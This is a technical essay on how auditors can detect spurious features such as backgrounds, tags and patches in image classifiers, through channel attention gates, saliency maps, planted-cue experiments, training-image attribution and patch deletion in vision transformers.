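An auditor can plot spatial weights over a photograph, but not channel weights, because they have no positions. For a layer with 512 channels, a squeeze-and-excitation (SE) block returns 512 numbers. *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation* (2026) describes each number as "broadcast" across all positions of the feature map. In a photograph of a duck on a lake, a weight of 0.9 for channel 212 applies to both the duck and the lake. The auditor can't interpret this weight without knowing what channel 212 responds to. It also helps to know which weights are worth examining, because some SE blocks in a trained network have very little effect.

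### How the weights differ by class and depth

In *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, Hu and colleagues examined the channel weights, or gates, which they call excitation activations, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They took 50 validation images from each of four very different classes (goldfish, pug, plane and cliff), sampled 50 channels per block, and compared each channel's average gate value between classes. The network's four stages are numbered 2 to 5, and the last has three blocks.

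At the end of stage 2, the gates were almost the same for every class. At the end of stage 4 and in the first block of stage 5, they differed clearly by class. In the second block of stage 5, most gates were close to 1, which leaves the channels almost unchanged. In the third and last block, the pattern of gates was similar for all classes, apart from a modest difference in scale that the classifier could compensate for.

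This matters to auditors who check the last blocks because those are closest to the decision. If a water channel in the second block of stage 5 has a gate of 0.98, the bird channels probably have gates of about 0.98 too, so that value alone doesn't show that the block emphasizes water over birds. Hu and colleagues found that removing the SE blocks from the whole last stage raised top-5 error by less than 0.1 points. If they retrained the network without those blocks, as is usual in such comparisons, the result shows that a network can learn the task about as well without them. To learn whether an existing network depends on them, an auditor would still have to replace the gates with their averages.

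Stage 4 looks like a better place to start. Top-1 error was 23.30 percent without SE blocks and 22.28 percent with them in every stage. Adding them only to stage 2 lowered the error to 23.03 percent, only to stage 3 to 23.04 percent, and only to stage 4 to 22.68 percent. But stage 4 has more blocks than stage 2 or 3, so its larger gain may not come from the class-specific gates.

Class-specific gates may also favour the background rather than the object. Planes and pugs differ in their backgrounds as much as in their shapes. A network that strengthened its sky channels for planes would produce the same kind of plot, so class averages cannot show whether the gates respond to the object or its background.

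These plots are in some tension with Huang and colleagues' finding that most channels of an SE network have nearly the same weight for every image. Hu and colleagues saw the gates vary even among images of goldfish, especially in later layers. Both could be right if a minority of channels accounts for most of the variation. The plots come without summary statistics, and measuring the spread of each gate takes one pass over the test images, so for a new network I would measure it rather than rely on either result.

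In another experiment, Hu and colleagues computed the gates separately at each position, using the same number of parameters but without averaging over the image. The top-1 error was 22.93 percent, so roughly two thirds of the gain from SE disappeared. The gates evidently benefit from information about the whole image, including the background. A lake can therefore change the gate of a channel that responds only to birds, as in the earlier worked example, where removing the water raised the value at the bird's head. An auditor who only checks whether the highest gates belong to bird channels would miss this influence from the background.

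### Labelling channels as core or spurious

Interpreting the gates requires knowing what the channels respond to. For *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi had people judge this from examples. They started with a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, which means it learned from training images perturbed by an attack. Single channels in such networks tend to be easier for people to interpret.

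The last layer before the classifier has 2,048 channels, which is too many to inspect for every class. Singla and Feizi ranked them by their average contribution to the class score. For class $i$ and channel $j$, the importance is

$$IV_{i,j} = \bar r_j(i)\,w_{i,j}$$

where $\bar r_j(i)$ is the channel's average value over training images that the network assigns to class $i$, and $w_{i,j}$ is the classifier's weight. A channel with an average of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to the score. They kept the top five channels for each class.

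Five crowd workers then judged each channel using the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of those images, and versions altered to activate the channel more strongly. The altered images help when a heatmap covers two things. One heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and the altered image made the wires more prominent, so the channel was responding to wires. A channel counted as core for a class if most workers chose "main object", and as spurious if most chose a separate object or the background.

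Workers judged 160 of 1,160 channel and class pairs to be spurious. The pairs covered 232 classes, and 93 of these had at least one spurious channel. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", workers judged all five channels spurious. These rates don't describe ImageNet as a whole, because Singla and Feizi chose classes on which several models did especially well or badly.

A label based on five images is useful only if the channel responds to the same thing in other images. For each spurious channel, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images in the class that activated the channel most and asked workers to compare the top five of these with the bottom five. In 152 of 160 cases, the majority said that the heatmaps showed the same attribute. This supports the labels well for strongly activating images. The check covered only spurious channels, and it left out the other 95 percent of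 each class, where the channel activates less strongly and may respond to something else.

The labels also don't match what SE gates scale. They describe channels after the last block has added its shortcut, but an SE block scales only the residual branch before that addition, so a low gate on a "water" channel may not remove the water signal. Hu and colleagues also found the gates least informative in the last stage, where labelling is easiest. Gates in the earlier stage 4 are more informative, but the simple importance formula no longer applies there because several nonlinear layers lie between those channels and the score.

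### Combinations of channels

*Spurious Features Everywhere*, by Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, raises the more basic objection that a single channel is often the wrong unit. With 2,048 channels for 1,000 classes, classes have to share channels, and some channels were labeled "core" for one class and "spurious" for another even though the images looked quite different. The top five channels for a class may also show much the same images. For the hummingbird class, they missed the bird feeder, which appears in about 15 percent of the training images and is partly visible in another 15 percent.

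Neuhaus and colleagues looked for combinations of channels instead. They multiplied each channel's value by its classifier weight for class $k$, which gives a vector $\psi_k(x)$ whose entries add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Principal component analysis then finds the directions $v_l$ in which these vectors vary most among training images of the class. The contribution of direction $l$ to the score is

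$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{l,j}\Big)\sum_j v_{l,j}\big(\psi_{k,j}(x)-\bar\psi_{k,j}\big)$$

where $j$ runs over the channels and $\bar\psi_k$ is the class average. The contributions of all directions and a constant add up to the score exactly.

For each direction, the researchers also altered a plain grey image to increase $\alpha_l$. If this produced a bird feeder without a bird, and the network confidently called it a hummingbird, the feeder alone was probably enough for that prediction. One researcher inspected the ten most promising directions per class, which took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained. The extension of *Salient ImageNet* to all classes had found 630 in 357 classes, but it used weaker criteria, so the lower count does not mean that the newer method misses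 more.

The more convincing evidence comes from photographs that contain the feature but not the object. Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 such images for each of 100 features and measured how well a classifier's score for the object's class separates them from images of that class, using AU-ROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The robust ResNet-50 scored 0.630. ConvNeXt-L, a much more accurate convolutional network, scored 0.803 when trained on ImageNet alone and 0.910 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with more classes.

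The lowest figure looks worse than it would on a random sample because of how the researchers selected the images. They used the robust network to rank the candidates and kept only images that at least two of four classifiers, including the robust network, had mistaken for the class. ConvNeXt-L's errors are better evidence that the problem extends beyond the network in which the features were found, because ConvNeXt-L was not one of the four, although a smaller version of it was.

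The same work helps auditors avoid labelling other networks from scratch. For a spurious direction in the robust network, it finds the direction in a second network whose activations vary most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the training images. Removing the positive contributions of the labelled directions raised the robust network's AU-ROC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points, so the directions did affect the decision. But such a direction usually involves many channels, and an SE block has no single gate for it, so the auditor has to add up the effects of the gates on all those channels.

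### Channels under attack

Adversarial perturbations also change channel activations. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) used ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks to compare ordinary CIFAR-10 test images with versions perturbed by 20 steps of PGD. They measured the average activations of the 512 channels in the last layer before the classifier. In normally trained networks, the perturbed images produced higher averages overall and spread the activity more evenly across channels. Channels that ordinary images of a class rarely activated became active often, and some of the usual ones became active less often.

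Adversarial training mostly removed the difference in magnitude. It also brought the activation frequencies closer together, but attacks still activated many of the rarely used channels, roughly those ranked 350 to 500. An SE block computes its gates from channel averages, so an attack that changes those averages can also change the gates.

Bai and colleagues responded with a module called Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS), which is itself a form of channel attention. A small auxiliary classifier predicts the class from the channel averages. Its weights for a class, $M_c$, then serve as the channel weights:

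$$\tilde f = f\otimes M_y \ \text{ in training}, \qquad \tilde f = f\otimes M_{\hat y}\ \text{ in use}$$

Here $y$ is the true label and $\hat y$ is the auxiliary classifier's prediction. Using $\hat y$ in place of $y$ is a weakness. If an attack makes the auxiliary classifier mistake a cat for a dog, the module applies the dog weights to the cat's channels and may reinforce the error.

In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) later questioned whether CAS suppresses the channels it is supposed to. They pointed out that Bai and colleagues had not shown that the suppressed channels were the over-activated ones, and concluded that CAS was not guaranteed to improve robustness. Yan and colleagues were proposing a competing module, but this criticism seems fair, because a channel that rarely fires for cats may still be good evidence for a cat when it does.

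Yan and colleagues therefore ranked the channels by their classifier weights for the class instead of by frequency. In a normally trained ResNet-18, attacks tended to amplify channels that count against the correct class. After adversarial training, about 150 channels at the low end of this ranking were still much more active under attack. Where the most active channels ranked also depended on the class. For "automobile", which the network classified correctly 69.0 percent of the time under attack, they were usually the ones with the largest positive weights. For "cat", which it classified correctly 16.7 percent of the time, they were somewhat further down the ranking.

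Their own module, CIFS, scales channels by an estimate of how much each supports the leading classes. It addresses the problem with $M_{\hat y}$ by using the gradients of at least two class scores, in case the first guess is wrong. Neither team labelled the channels by content, so although their results show that an attack raises channels opposed to the correct class, they don't show whether those channels respond to backgrounds, other objects or patterns that no person would recognise.

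These defences are also limited because they scale every activation in a channel by the same factor. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) proposes a separate factor for each activation. The same limitation matters for spurious cues, provided that one channel responds to both the object and the background.

### Deep Attention Reweighting

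*Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its main test case was Dominoes, a dataset of images that each show a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 picture. The label is the picture's class, one of ten, and about 95 percent of the training images pair the picture with a particular digit assigned to that class. The picture is the core part and the digit is the spurious part. A researcher can replace either one without changing the other, which is much harder in a photograph of a duck on a lake.

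Their measure, the Core Effect Percentage (CEP), compares the effects of the two replacements. Let $f(x)$ be the output for image $x$, $x'_{core}$ a picture taken from another image, and $x'_{spu}$ a digit taken from another image. Then

$$E_{core}(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(x \mid do(x_{core}=x'_{core}))\rVert_1$$

$$E_{spu}(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(x \mid do(x_{spu}=x'_{spu}))\rVert_1$$

$$\mathrm{CEP} = \mathbb E_x\left[\frac{E_{core}(x)}{E_{core}(x)+E_{spu}(x)}\right]\times 100\%$$

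The notation $do(\cdot)$ stands for the replacement, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute changes. If a new picture changes the outputs by 6 and a new digit changes them by 2, the picture contributes $6/8 = 75$ percent of the change. Since $f$ can be the whole network, one channel or one position within a channel, the measure also shows where the network mixes the two parts.

In a ResNet-18 after ordinary training, many of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer had a CEP near 50 percent, so they responded about equally to the digit and the picture. Most individual positions within those channels had a CEP close to 0 or 100 percent, so they responded mainly to one or the other. Global average pooling, the usual next step, averages each channel over all positions and so mixes the digit and picture responses.

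The digit and the picture never overlap in Dominoes, so separating them by position is unusually easy. The result for whole channels is more informative for an auditor, because the network mixed digits and pictures within channels even though the layout of the images did not prevent it from using separate ones.

Chew and Wang then tried to reduce the reliance on digits without retraining the entire network. They started from Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), an established method that retrains only the last layer on a small set of images in which the spurious cue does not predict the label. Their method, Deep Attention Reweighting (DAR), also replaces the average pooling with an attention module and trains it together with the last layer. The module compares learned query vectors with the features at each position and averages the features using softmax weights. It does this twice so that the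 first pass can adapt the queries to the image. Several heads compute separate sets of weights, which makes the module more flexible than spatial attention with a single weight per position.

The table gives the CEP of the network's output and, for comparison, the share of Grad-CAM mass on the half of the map that corresponds to the picture.

| Network | CEP of output (%) | Grad-CAM mass on core half (%) |
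|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9 | 66.8 |
| Last layer retrained (DFR) | 81.6 | 70.0 |
| DFR with an extra fully connected layer | 83.0 | 82.5 |
| DFR with the last convolutional layer also retrained | 85.7 | 79.6 |
| Spatial attention and last layer retrained (DAR) | 95.2 | 95.8 |
| DAR-Spu | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| Trained on data with uninformative digits | 95.6 | 91.0 |

DAR almost reached the CEP of the network that had no reason to use digits. Extra capacity probably doesn't explain this, because retraining the last convolutional layer involved considerably more parameters and helped less. The two measures mostly agree on the order of the networks, but with DFR the Grad-CAM share rose by only 3.2 points while CEP rose by 11.7. An auditor with only the Grad-CAM maps would have underestimated how much retraining the last layer helped.

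DAR-Spu has the same design, but Chew and Wang trained it to predict the spurious attribute, here the digit, instead of the picture's class. Its CEP of 6.1 percent shows that the module can select the digit as readily as the picture. The attention mechanism has no built-in preference for core features, and DAR scored high because it was trained on labels that the digit could no longer predict.

CEP adds up changes in all outputs, so it counts changes in the scores of irrelevant classes even when the margin stays the same. A high CEP also doesn't guarantee correct predictions, since a network can depend on the picture and still misclassify it. Chew and Wang tested accuracy separately on six benchmarks, using ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. The next table gives average accuracy over all images in which the usual association between cue and label does not hold. This average can be higher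 than worst-group accuracy.

| Benchmark | Spurious cue | Ordinary training | DFR | DAR | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | digit | 67.5 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 78.9 |
| Spawrious (dog breeds) | scenery | 89.2 | 94.6 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| Waterbirds | background | 67.4 | 73.3 | 74.6 | 76.7 |
| Spuco-Animals | background | 39.8 | 63.2 | 67.1 | 65.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | gender | 90.8 | 96.2 | 97.4 | 95.0 |
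| UrbanCars | background and nearby objects | 73.0 | 87.1 | 89.7 | 82.2 |

DAR did better than DFR on all six benchmarks, but other methods beat it on Waterbirds and Spawrious, and its lead over the next-best method on Dominoes was negligible. Its gain over DFR was only 1.2 points on CelebA, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 0.5 over three training runs, and 1.3 points on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds result is a little disappointing for a method designed to separate regions, because the bird and the background are in different places. Chew and Wang report CEP only for Dominoes, so it is unclear whether the remaining errors on Waterbirds come from the background or from poor features for recognising birds.

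They also tried coloured handwritten digits, where the colour is the spurious cue and occupies the same positions as the digit. DAR did about as well as DFR there, as expected, because no choice of positions can separate a digit from its colour. Channel attention might do better here if the network had separate channels for colour and shape.

### One weight for the bird and the water

With mixed channels, a channel weight cannot do what a spatial weight can. Suppose a network has two channels, A and B, that both respond to a bird and to the water behind it:

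| Channel | Total over the bird | Total over the water | Bird's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| B | 2 | 3 | 40% |

A gate of 0.5 on channel A gives 1.5 for the bird and 1 for the water, and the bird's share is still 60 percent. Over both channels, the share is

$$\frac{3s_A + 2s_B}{5s_A + 5s_B}$$

which lies between 40 and 60 percent for any positive gates $s_A$ and $s_B$. Even a module that shuts off channel B completely cannot get above 60. Spatial weights of 0.9 on the bird and 0.1 on the water would raise the share to 90 percent.

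Later layers can get around this by subtracting channels. If the classifier computes $3A - 2B$, the water cancels ($6 - 6 = 0$) and the bird contributes $9 - 4 = 5$. This may be how retraining the last layer helps. But the water cancels only when its values in channels A and B are in the ratio 2 to 3. If a different lake gives 2 in channel A and 4 in channel B, the water contributes $6 - 8 = -2$. A gate can also change the ratio. With $s_A = 0.5$ and $s_B = 1$, the water in the original image contributes $3 - 6 = -3$ and the bird only $4.5 - 4 = 0.5$.

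A crowd worker who saw heatmaps of channel A might reasonably label it "bird". A high gate on A would then look like attention to the core feature, even though the gate strengthens the channel's response to the water by the same factor as its response to the bird. The auditor should therefore measure each channel's responses to the bird and the background separately, for instance with CEP, before interpreting its gate.

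Replacing the background behind the bird would also show how the water affects the decision. The auditor records the gates for a duck on a lake and for the same duck on land, then reruns the lake image with the land image's gates. Any change in the margin comes from the water's influence on the gates. Keeping the lake image's gates and replacing only the background shows how much the water affects the decision through the channels themselves. A module could pass one test and fail the other.

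## Spurious cues that the maps reveal and miss

An auditor usually doesn't know which cues a classifier relies on, and so can't tell whether a heat map is correct. Researchers can create a known cue by adding a mark to the training images of one class. They confirm by intervention that the trained network relies on the mark, then check whether the maps show it.

### A hospital tag on X-rays

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. For the hand X-rays, the task was to sort patients into five age categories. Before training, the researchers altered the images of one class by pasting in a hospital's tag, adding a pair of vertical stripes, or blurring the background.

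To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they added it to images that the network did not already assign to the marked class $j$. With $x + c$ for the image with the cue added, their spurious score is

$$\Pr\big(\hat y(x+c) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big)$$

If the tag moves 180 of 200 such X-rays into the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.9. A network counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. Without this step, a map that leaves out the tag could be correct, because the network might not use the tag.

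Adebayo and colleagues tested four attribution methods, all based on the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. The input gradient method uses this gradient unchanged. SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients adds it up along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network. For test images that contain the cue, the table gives the SSIM, an index of visual similarity, between each method's maps and an ideal map that marks only the cue. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

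| Method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, normal network | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, normal network | Hands, network uses blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

The maps show the tag whether or not the network uses it. On the dog photographs, the input gradient of a normal network resembled the tag-only map slightly more than the input gradient of a network that depended on the tag did. An auditor who sees a bright tag there therefore learns almost nothing about whether the network uses it. These methods probably respond to the tag's sharp edges.

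An auditor who already suspects that a classifier relies on a tag has little need for a map, because pasting the tag into other images tests this directly. Adebayo and colleagues recommend using maps to confirm a suspected visible cue, on images that contain it and for the class it accompanies. But the maps in their study produced false alarms, which are a good reason to add the pasting test.

A high similarity score can mean very little without a baseline. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) applied the same measure, SSIM, to artificial heat maps for simple shapes. A perfect map scored 1.000 and a map of pure noise scored 0.965. SSIM depends on how the maps are scaled, so the figure for noise does not carry over to X-rays.

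Neither team tested attention modules. The results concern attribution maps, which are also what most papers on attention modules present as evidence.

### Maps from networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and others proposed an older check that needs no planted cue. They replaced a network's learned parameters with random ones, or trained it on shuffled labels, and checked whether the maps changed. A map that explains what the network has learned should change a great deal. Some methods produced similar maps anyway, according to Bacha and George's summary in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025).

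Adebayo and colleagues link this failure to methods that keep only positive values during backpropagation, whose maps hardly depend on the network's higher layers. Guided backpropagation is one such method, and its scores in the planted-cue experiment fit this explanation. On hand X-rays without a tag, its maps for a spurious and a normal network had a similarity of 0.75, while the other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39. It also had the highest scores for finding the tag, so a test with only spurious networks would have ranked it first even though it was the least informative method.

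A randomisation test can be too harsh, because a trained network and a random one can produce similar maps without either map being wrong. If each picture shows a white shape on black, even a random network responds mainly to the shape, and a trained one may have learned to use the same pixels. The test is fairer on crowded images, where the network could have used several things. A method whose maps change completely with the weights passes the test but may still leave out the cue, as Grad-CAM does in an example below.

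### When the audited image lacks the cue

The hospital might give the auditor only X-rays without tags. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing maps of spurious and normal networks on such images, and concluded that the maps could not reliably expose the tag. The evidence for this is less clear than they suggest. The input gradient had a similarity of 0.37 on hands, which is weak by their own scale, so the maps of the two networks did differ. But two normal networks from separate training runs might differ just as much, and comparing those would be the natural baseline.

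Cardozo and colleagues looked for hidden information in such differences. For each planted cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier, the detector, to tell from a single map which kind of network produced it, using 70 networks of each kind for training and the other 30 for testing. The table gives the detector's accuracy on maps from integrated gradients, where guessing would give 50 percent. The square cue is a small mark in the corner, and the noise cue covers every pixel. dSprites contains flat shapes, and 3D Shapes contains rendered solids.

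| Dataset and cue | Marked class, cue absent (%) | Other classes, cue absent (%) | Marked class, cue present (%) | Other classes, cue present (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 84 | 59 | 90 | 92 |
| dSprites, noise | 86 | 61 | 87 | 68 |
| 3D Shapes, square | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3D Shapes, noise | 100 | 98 | 99 | 98 |

On 3D Shapes, the detector was almost never wrong, even for images from an unrelated class without the cue, where Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the maps that a person could use. This corrects the claim that the maps contain no evidence of an unseen cue. It doesn't help an auditor much yet, because the detector was trained on 70 networks with exactly the cue it was later tested on. The cue was unknown only in that nobody pointed it out in the image, and someone who could train those networks would already know what to look for. The detector may also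 have responded to other effects of the two training procedures.

Grad-CAM can fail to reveal a spurious cue even when the network misclassifies an image because it relies on that cue. Bacha and George trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep. The test images had no square, and the network often classified the sheep in them as cows. For one such error, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep. A developer might conclude that the network had used the right part of the image but had difficulty classifying the animal.

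Grad-CAM can show which features raised a class score, but not that the score is low because a feature is missing. For example, let the sheep score be $4p + w$, where $p$ is the response to the patch and $w$ the response to wool, and let the cow score always be 2. A training sheep has $p = w = 1$ and scores 5. A test sheep without the patch has $p = 0$ and $w = 1$, so it scores 1 and the network classifies it as a cow. Grad-CAM multiplies each channel by its importance, and the patch channel is zero everywhere, so the map for the sheep score shows only the wool.

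### Tracing the error to training images

Bacha and George found the patch by looking at the training images. For each image they computed the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the network's parameters, which describes how the network would change if it learned from that image. A training step that lowers the loss on a training image by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes the loss on the test image by about

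$$-\varepsilon\,\frac{g_{test}\cdot g_{train}}{\lVert g_{train}\rVert^2}$$

To rank the training images they used a version that ignores the lengths of both gradients:

$$S = \frac{g_{test}\cdot g_{train}}{\lVert g_{test}\rVert\,\lVert g_{train}\rVert}$$

A positive $S$ means that learning from the training image would also help with the test image. This score was chosen partly because earlier work had found that it passes a randomisation test. The new step is to differentiate $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training image, which gives a heat map of that image instead of the test image.

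The highest-ranked training images showed sheep with the patch, but this ranking alone is weak evidence, since every sheep in the training set seems to have had a patch. The more informative evidence is the heat map of the top-ranked image, which was brightest on the patch.

In the two-channel example, the gradients point along $(0, 1)$ for the test sheep and $(p, w)$ for a training sheep, so $S = w/\sqrt{p^2 + w^2}$. At $p = w = 1$, the derivative of $S$ is −0.35 with respect to the patch and 0.35 with respect to the wool. The patch is as prominent on the map as the wool, even though the test image has no patch. The negative sign means that the training image would be more useful for this test sheep without its patch. A bright area on such a map therefore marks something that affects the link between two images, but showing that the network relies on it requires an intervention.

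Bacha and George tested the maps on CIFAR-10. They kept the 20 percent of a training image's pixels with the highest values in the map, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network on the result for one step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, but it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20 percent instead. This is decent evidence about a single training step, but a network learns its shortcuts over thousands of steps.

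They also varied the share of dog images with a patch in a three-class version of CIFAR-10. As the share rose, the networks increasingly mistook ships with a patch for dogs, and the maps of the training images concentrated more on the patch. But the test ships contained the patch, so Grad-CAM might have highlighted it too. The claim that tracing works where Grad-CAM has nothing to highlight rests on one published image of a sheep.

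Adebayo and colleagues had been more pessimistic about ranking training images, finding that it exposed the cue only if the auditor started from an image that contained it. Part of the disagreement comes from their measure, the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the test image's class. That share stays the same whether or not those images have a tag. A person who looked at the images might have noticed the tags, as long as the cue was visible.

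### When the cue covers much of the image

In the same experiments, blur was the hardest cue for the maps to reveal. Across all methods and datasets, similarity to the ideal map was at most 0.35 for blur and at least 0.47 for the tag. The blur scores were low even though the test images contained the blur and the networks demonstrably relied on it.

A heat map shows differences between positions, so a cue spread evenly across the image leaves no bright spot. Suppose haze in a photograph contributes 0.10 to the class score in each of 49 cells, and a bird contributes another 0.05 in two of them. The haze accounts for 98 percent of the total. Plotting software commonly rescales the values so that the lowest becomes black, and the map then shows only the bird.

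Concept-based explanations also missed some of the spurious cues. Adebayo and colleagues tried TCAV, which tests whether a class score is sensitive to a concept that the auditor defines with example images, such as a set of X-rays with tags. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, even when they tested for blur explicitly. They also tried a method that finds candidate concepts by cutting images into segments. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25 percent of images and did not work for stripes or blur.

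Adding the cue to images still works as a test here, because the test doesn't depend on where the cue is. Adebayo and colleagues knew that their networks relied on blur because blurring the background changed the predictions. An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular cue could apply a standard set of changes (blur, noise, brightness, colour) and see whether any of them pushes images towards one class. This takes little effort, but it finds only the cues included in the set.

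### When the cue is part of the object

When a spurious cue overlaps the real evidence, an attention map cannot separate the two by location. This is the case for the eyeglasses label in the Attention-IoU experiments and the coloured digits in the tests of Deep Attention Reweighting.

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) trained networks to recognise grey hair in CelebA portraits, where the spurious cue, gender, is visible on the person. Of the 4,010 grey-haired people in the training set, 3,208 were labelled male. A map centred on the head could indicate that a network used hair colour or signs of gender, and a tighter map would not fully resolve the ambiguity, because hairstyle is also a clue to gender. Worst-group accuracy avoids this difficulty by comparing results for men and women. It was 94.1 percent for the best transformer and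 87.7 to 89.8 percent for three convolutional networks.

Where nobody has labelled the cue, an auditor could plant one inside the object, for example by painting a ring on each waterbird's leg, and see how the maps behave. The tags, stripes, blurred backgrounds and corner patches in the experiments above don't properly test cues inside the object.

### Attention rollout on Waterbirds

Ghosal and colleagues did present maps for Waterbirds, made with a method called attention rollout. It multiplies the attention tables of successive layers to estimate how much each final token draws on each patch of the original image:

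$$R = A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

This can reverse the impression that the last layer gives. Suppose an image has one bird patch and one water patch. In the last layer, both tokens give 90 percent of their attention to the bird token. But in the layer before, the bird token took 80 percent of its content from the water, and the water token took 90 percent from itself. Leaving out the skip connections, the final bird token then draws

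$$0.9\cdot 0.2 + 0.1\cdot 0.1 = 0.19$$

from the bird patch and 0.81 from the water patch. Rollout thus corrects for some of the mixing between positions, but it still uses only attention weights.

In example images for ViT-B/16, a transformer with 86 million parameters, every patch gave its highest rollout values to the same few patches on the bird, such as the beak and claws. The examples included a waterbird on land. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that self-attention guides the model to the parts of the image that matter for the label, but the group accuracies make it hard to attribute this to self-attention itself. The last column gives the share of correctly classified birds whose predicted label stayed the same on a different background.

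| Network | Pretraining data | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Same prediction on new background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 96.8 | 89.3 | 93.9 |
| ViT-Ti/16 (small) | ImageNet-21k | 89.5 | 71.7 | 77.6 |
| DeiT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | 85.9 | 44.6 | 71.9 |
| BiT-M-R50x3 (convolutional) | ImageNet-21k | 94.9 | 80.5 | 92.9 |
| BiT-S-R50x3 (convolutional) | ImageNet-1k | 87.0 | 60.3 | 77.8 |

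DeiT-B/16 has the same architecture as ViT-B/16 and differs only in its pretraining, which used about a tenth as many images and altered them differently. Yet its worst-group accuracy is 44.7 points lower, and is also lower than that of the convolutional network with the same pretraining data. Self-attention alone is therefore not enough to protect a model from relying on the background.

Ghosal and colleagues show Waterbirds maps only for ViT-B/16, the most robust network. Those maps are good, but readers can't tell from them whether a bad network would have had bad maps. Maps for DeiT-B/16 would have been a much better test of rollout. If they had moved to the background, rollout would have revealed the network's fault. If they had stayed on the beak, rollout would have been useless for this purpose.

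The figures in the last column may also be too favourable. The test used 11,788 pairs of images, which is the total number of photographs in CUB-200-2011, so it probably included birds from the training set. In a harder test, Ghosal and colleagues used AU-ROC to measure how well each network's confidence separated scenery without any bird from Waterbirds images. ViT-B/16 scored 0.91 and BiT-M-R50x3 only 0.59, although the two were within a point of each other on the background swaps.

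They also restricted each patch of ViT-B/16 to attending only to patches within a certain distance. Worst-group accuracy fell steadily as the distance shrank, and at a distance of two the network got every image in the smallest group wrong. Global attention evidently matters to this network. But the restriction applied only at test time, to a network trained with global attention, so the drop may be weak evidence about networks trained with local attention from the start.

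### Removing one patch at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, measured dependence without using attention weights. A transformer accepts any number of tokens, so they could delete a patch instead of painting it grey, which avoids reactions to the grey square itself. With $\hat y$ for the network's confidence in the correct class and $\hat y_{-k}$ for its confidence without patch $k$, the influence of the patch is

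$$\Delta_k = \hat y - \hat y_{-k}$$

The deletion happens before the layers mix the tokens, so $\Delta_k$ refers to a real place in the photograph. Some background tokens later take on information about the object, which is a serious problem for attention maps but does not distort $\Delta_k$.

Kang and colleagues then compared patches outside the annotated box around the object with those inside. Their average index divides the mean influence outside the box by the mean influence inside, and their maximum index does the same with the largest values. A value above 1 means the surroundings matter more than the object. They applied both indices to three versions of ViT-B/16, one trained with ordinary supervision and two trained without labels, using DINO and MAE. MAE trains a network to reconstruct hidden patches. "Easy" images in the table are the 26,317 ImageNet validation images that all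 three networks classified correctly, and "hard" images are the 12,458 that at least one got wrong. The researchers left out images where the box covered nearly everything.

| Index and images | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, easy | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Maximum, hard | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Average, easy | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Average, hard | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

On easy images, the network trained with DINO depended on the surroundings about half as much as the other two, although all three had the same architecture and predicted correctly. Kang and colleagues infer that the training method matters. There were too many images for chance differences between photographs to explain the gap, but with only one network per method, other differences in training might contribute to it. This gap and the one between ViT and DeiT on Waterbirds are fairly strong evidence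 that training affects reliance on the background more than the presence of attention does.

The paper's claim that correctly classified images have lower scores has weaker support. It holds for the maximum index, but the average index was higher on easy images than on hard ones for both the supervised network and MAE.

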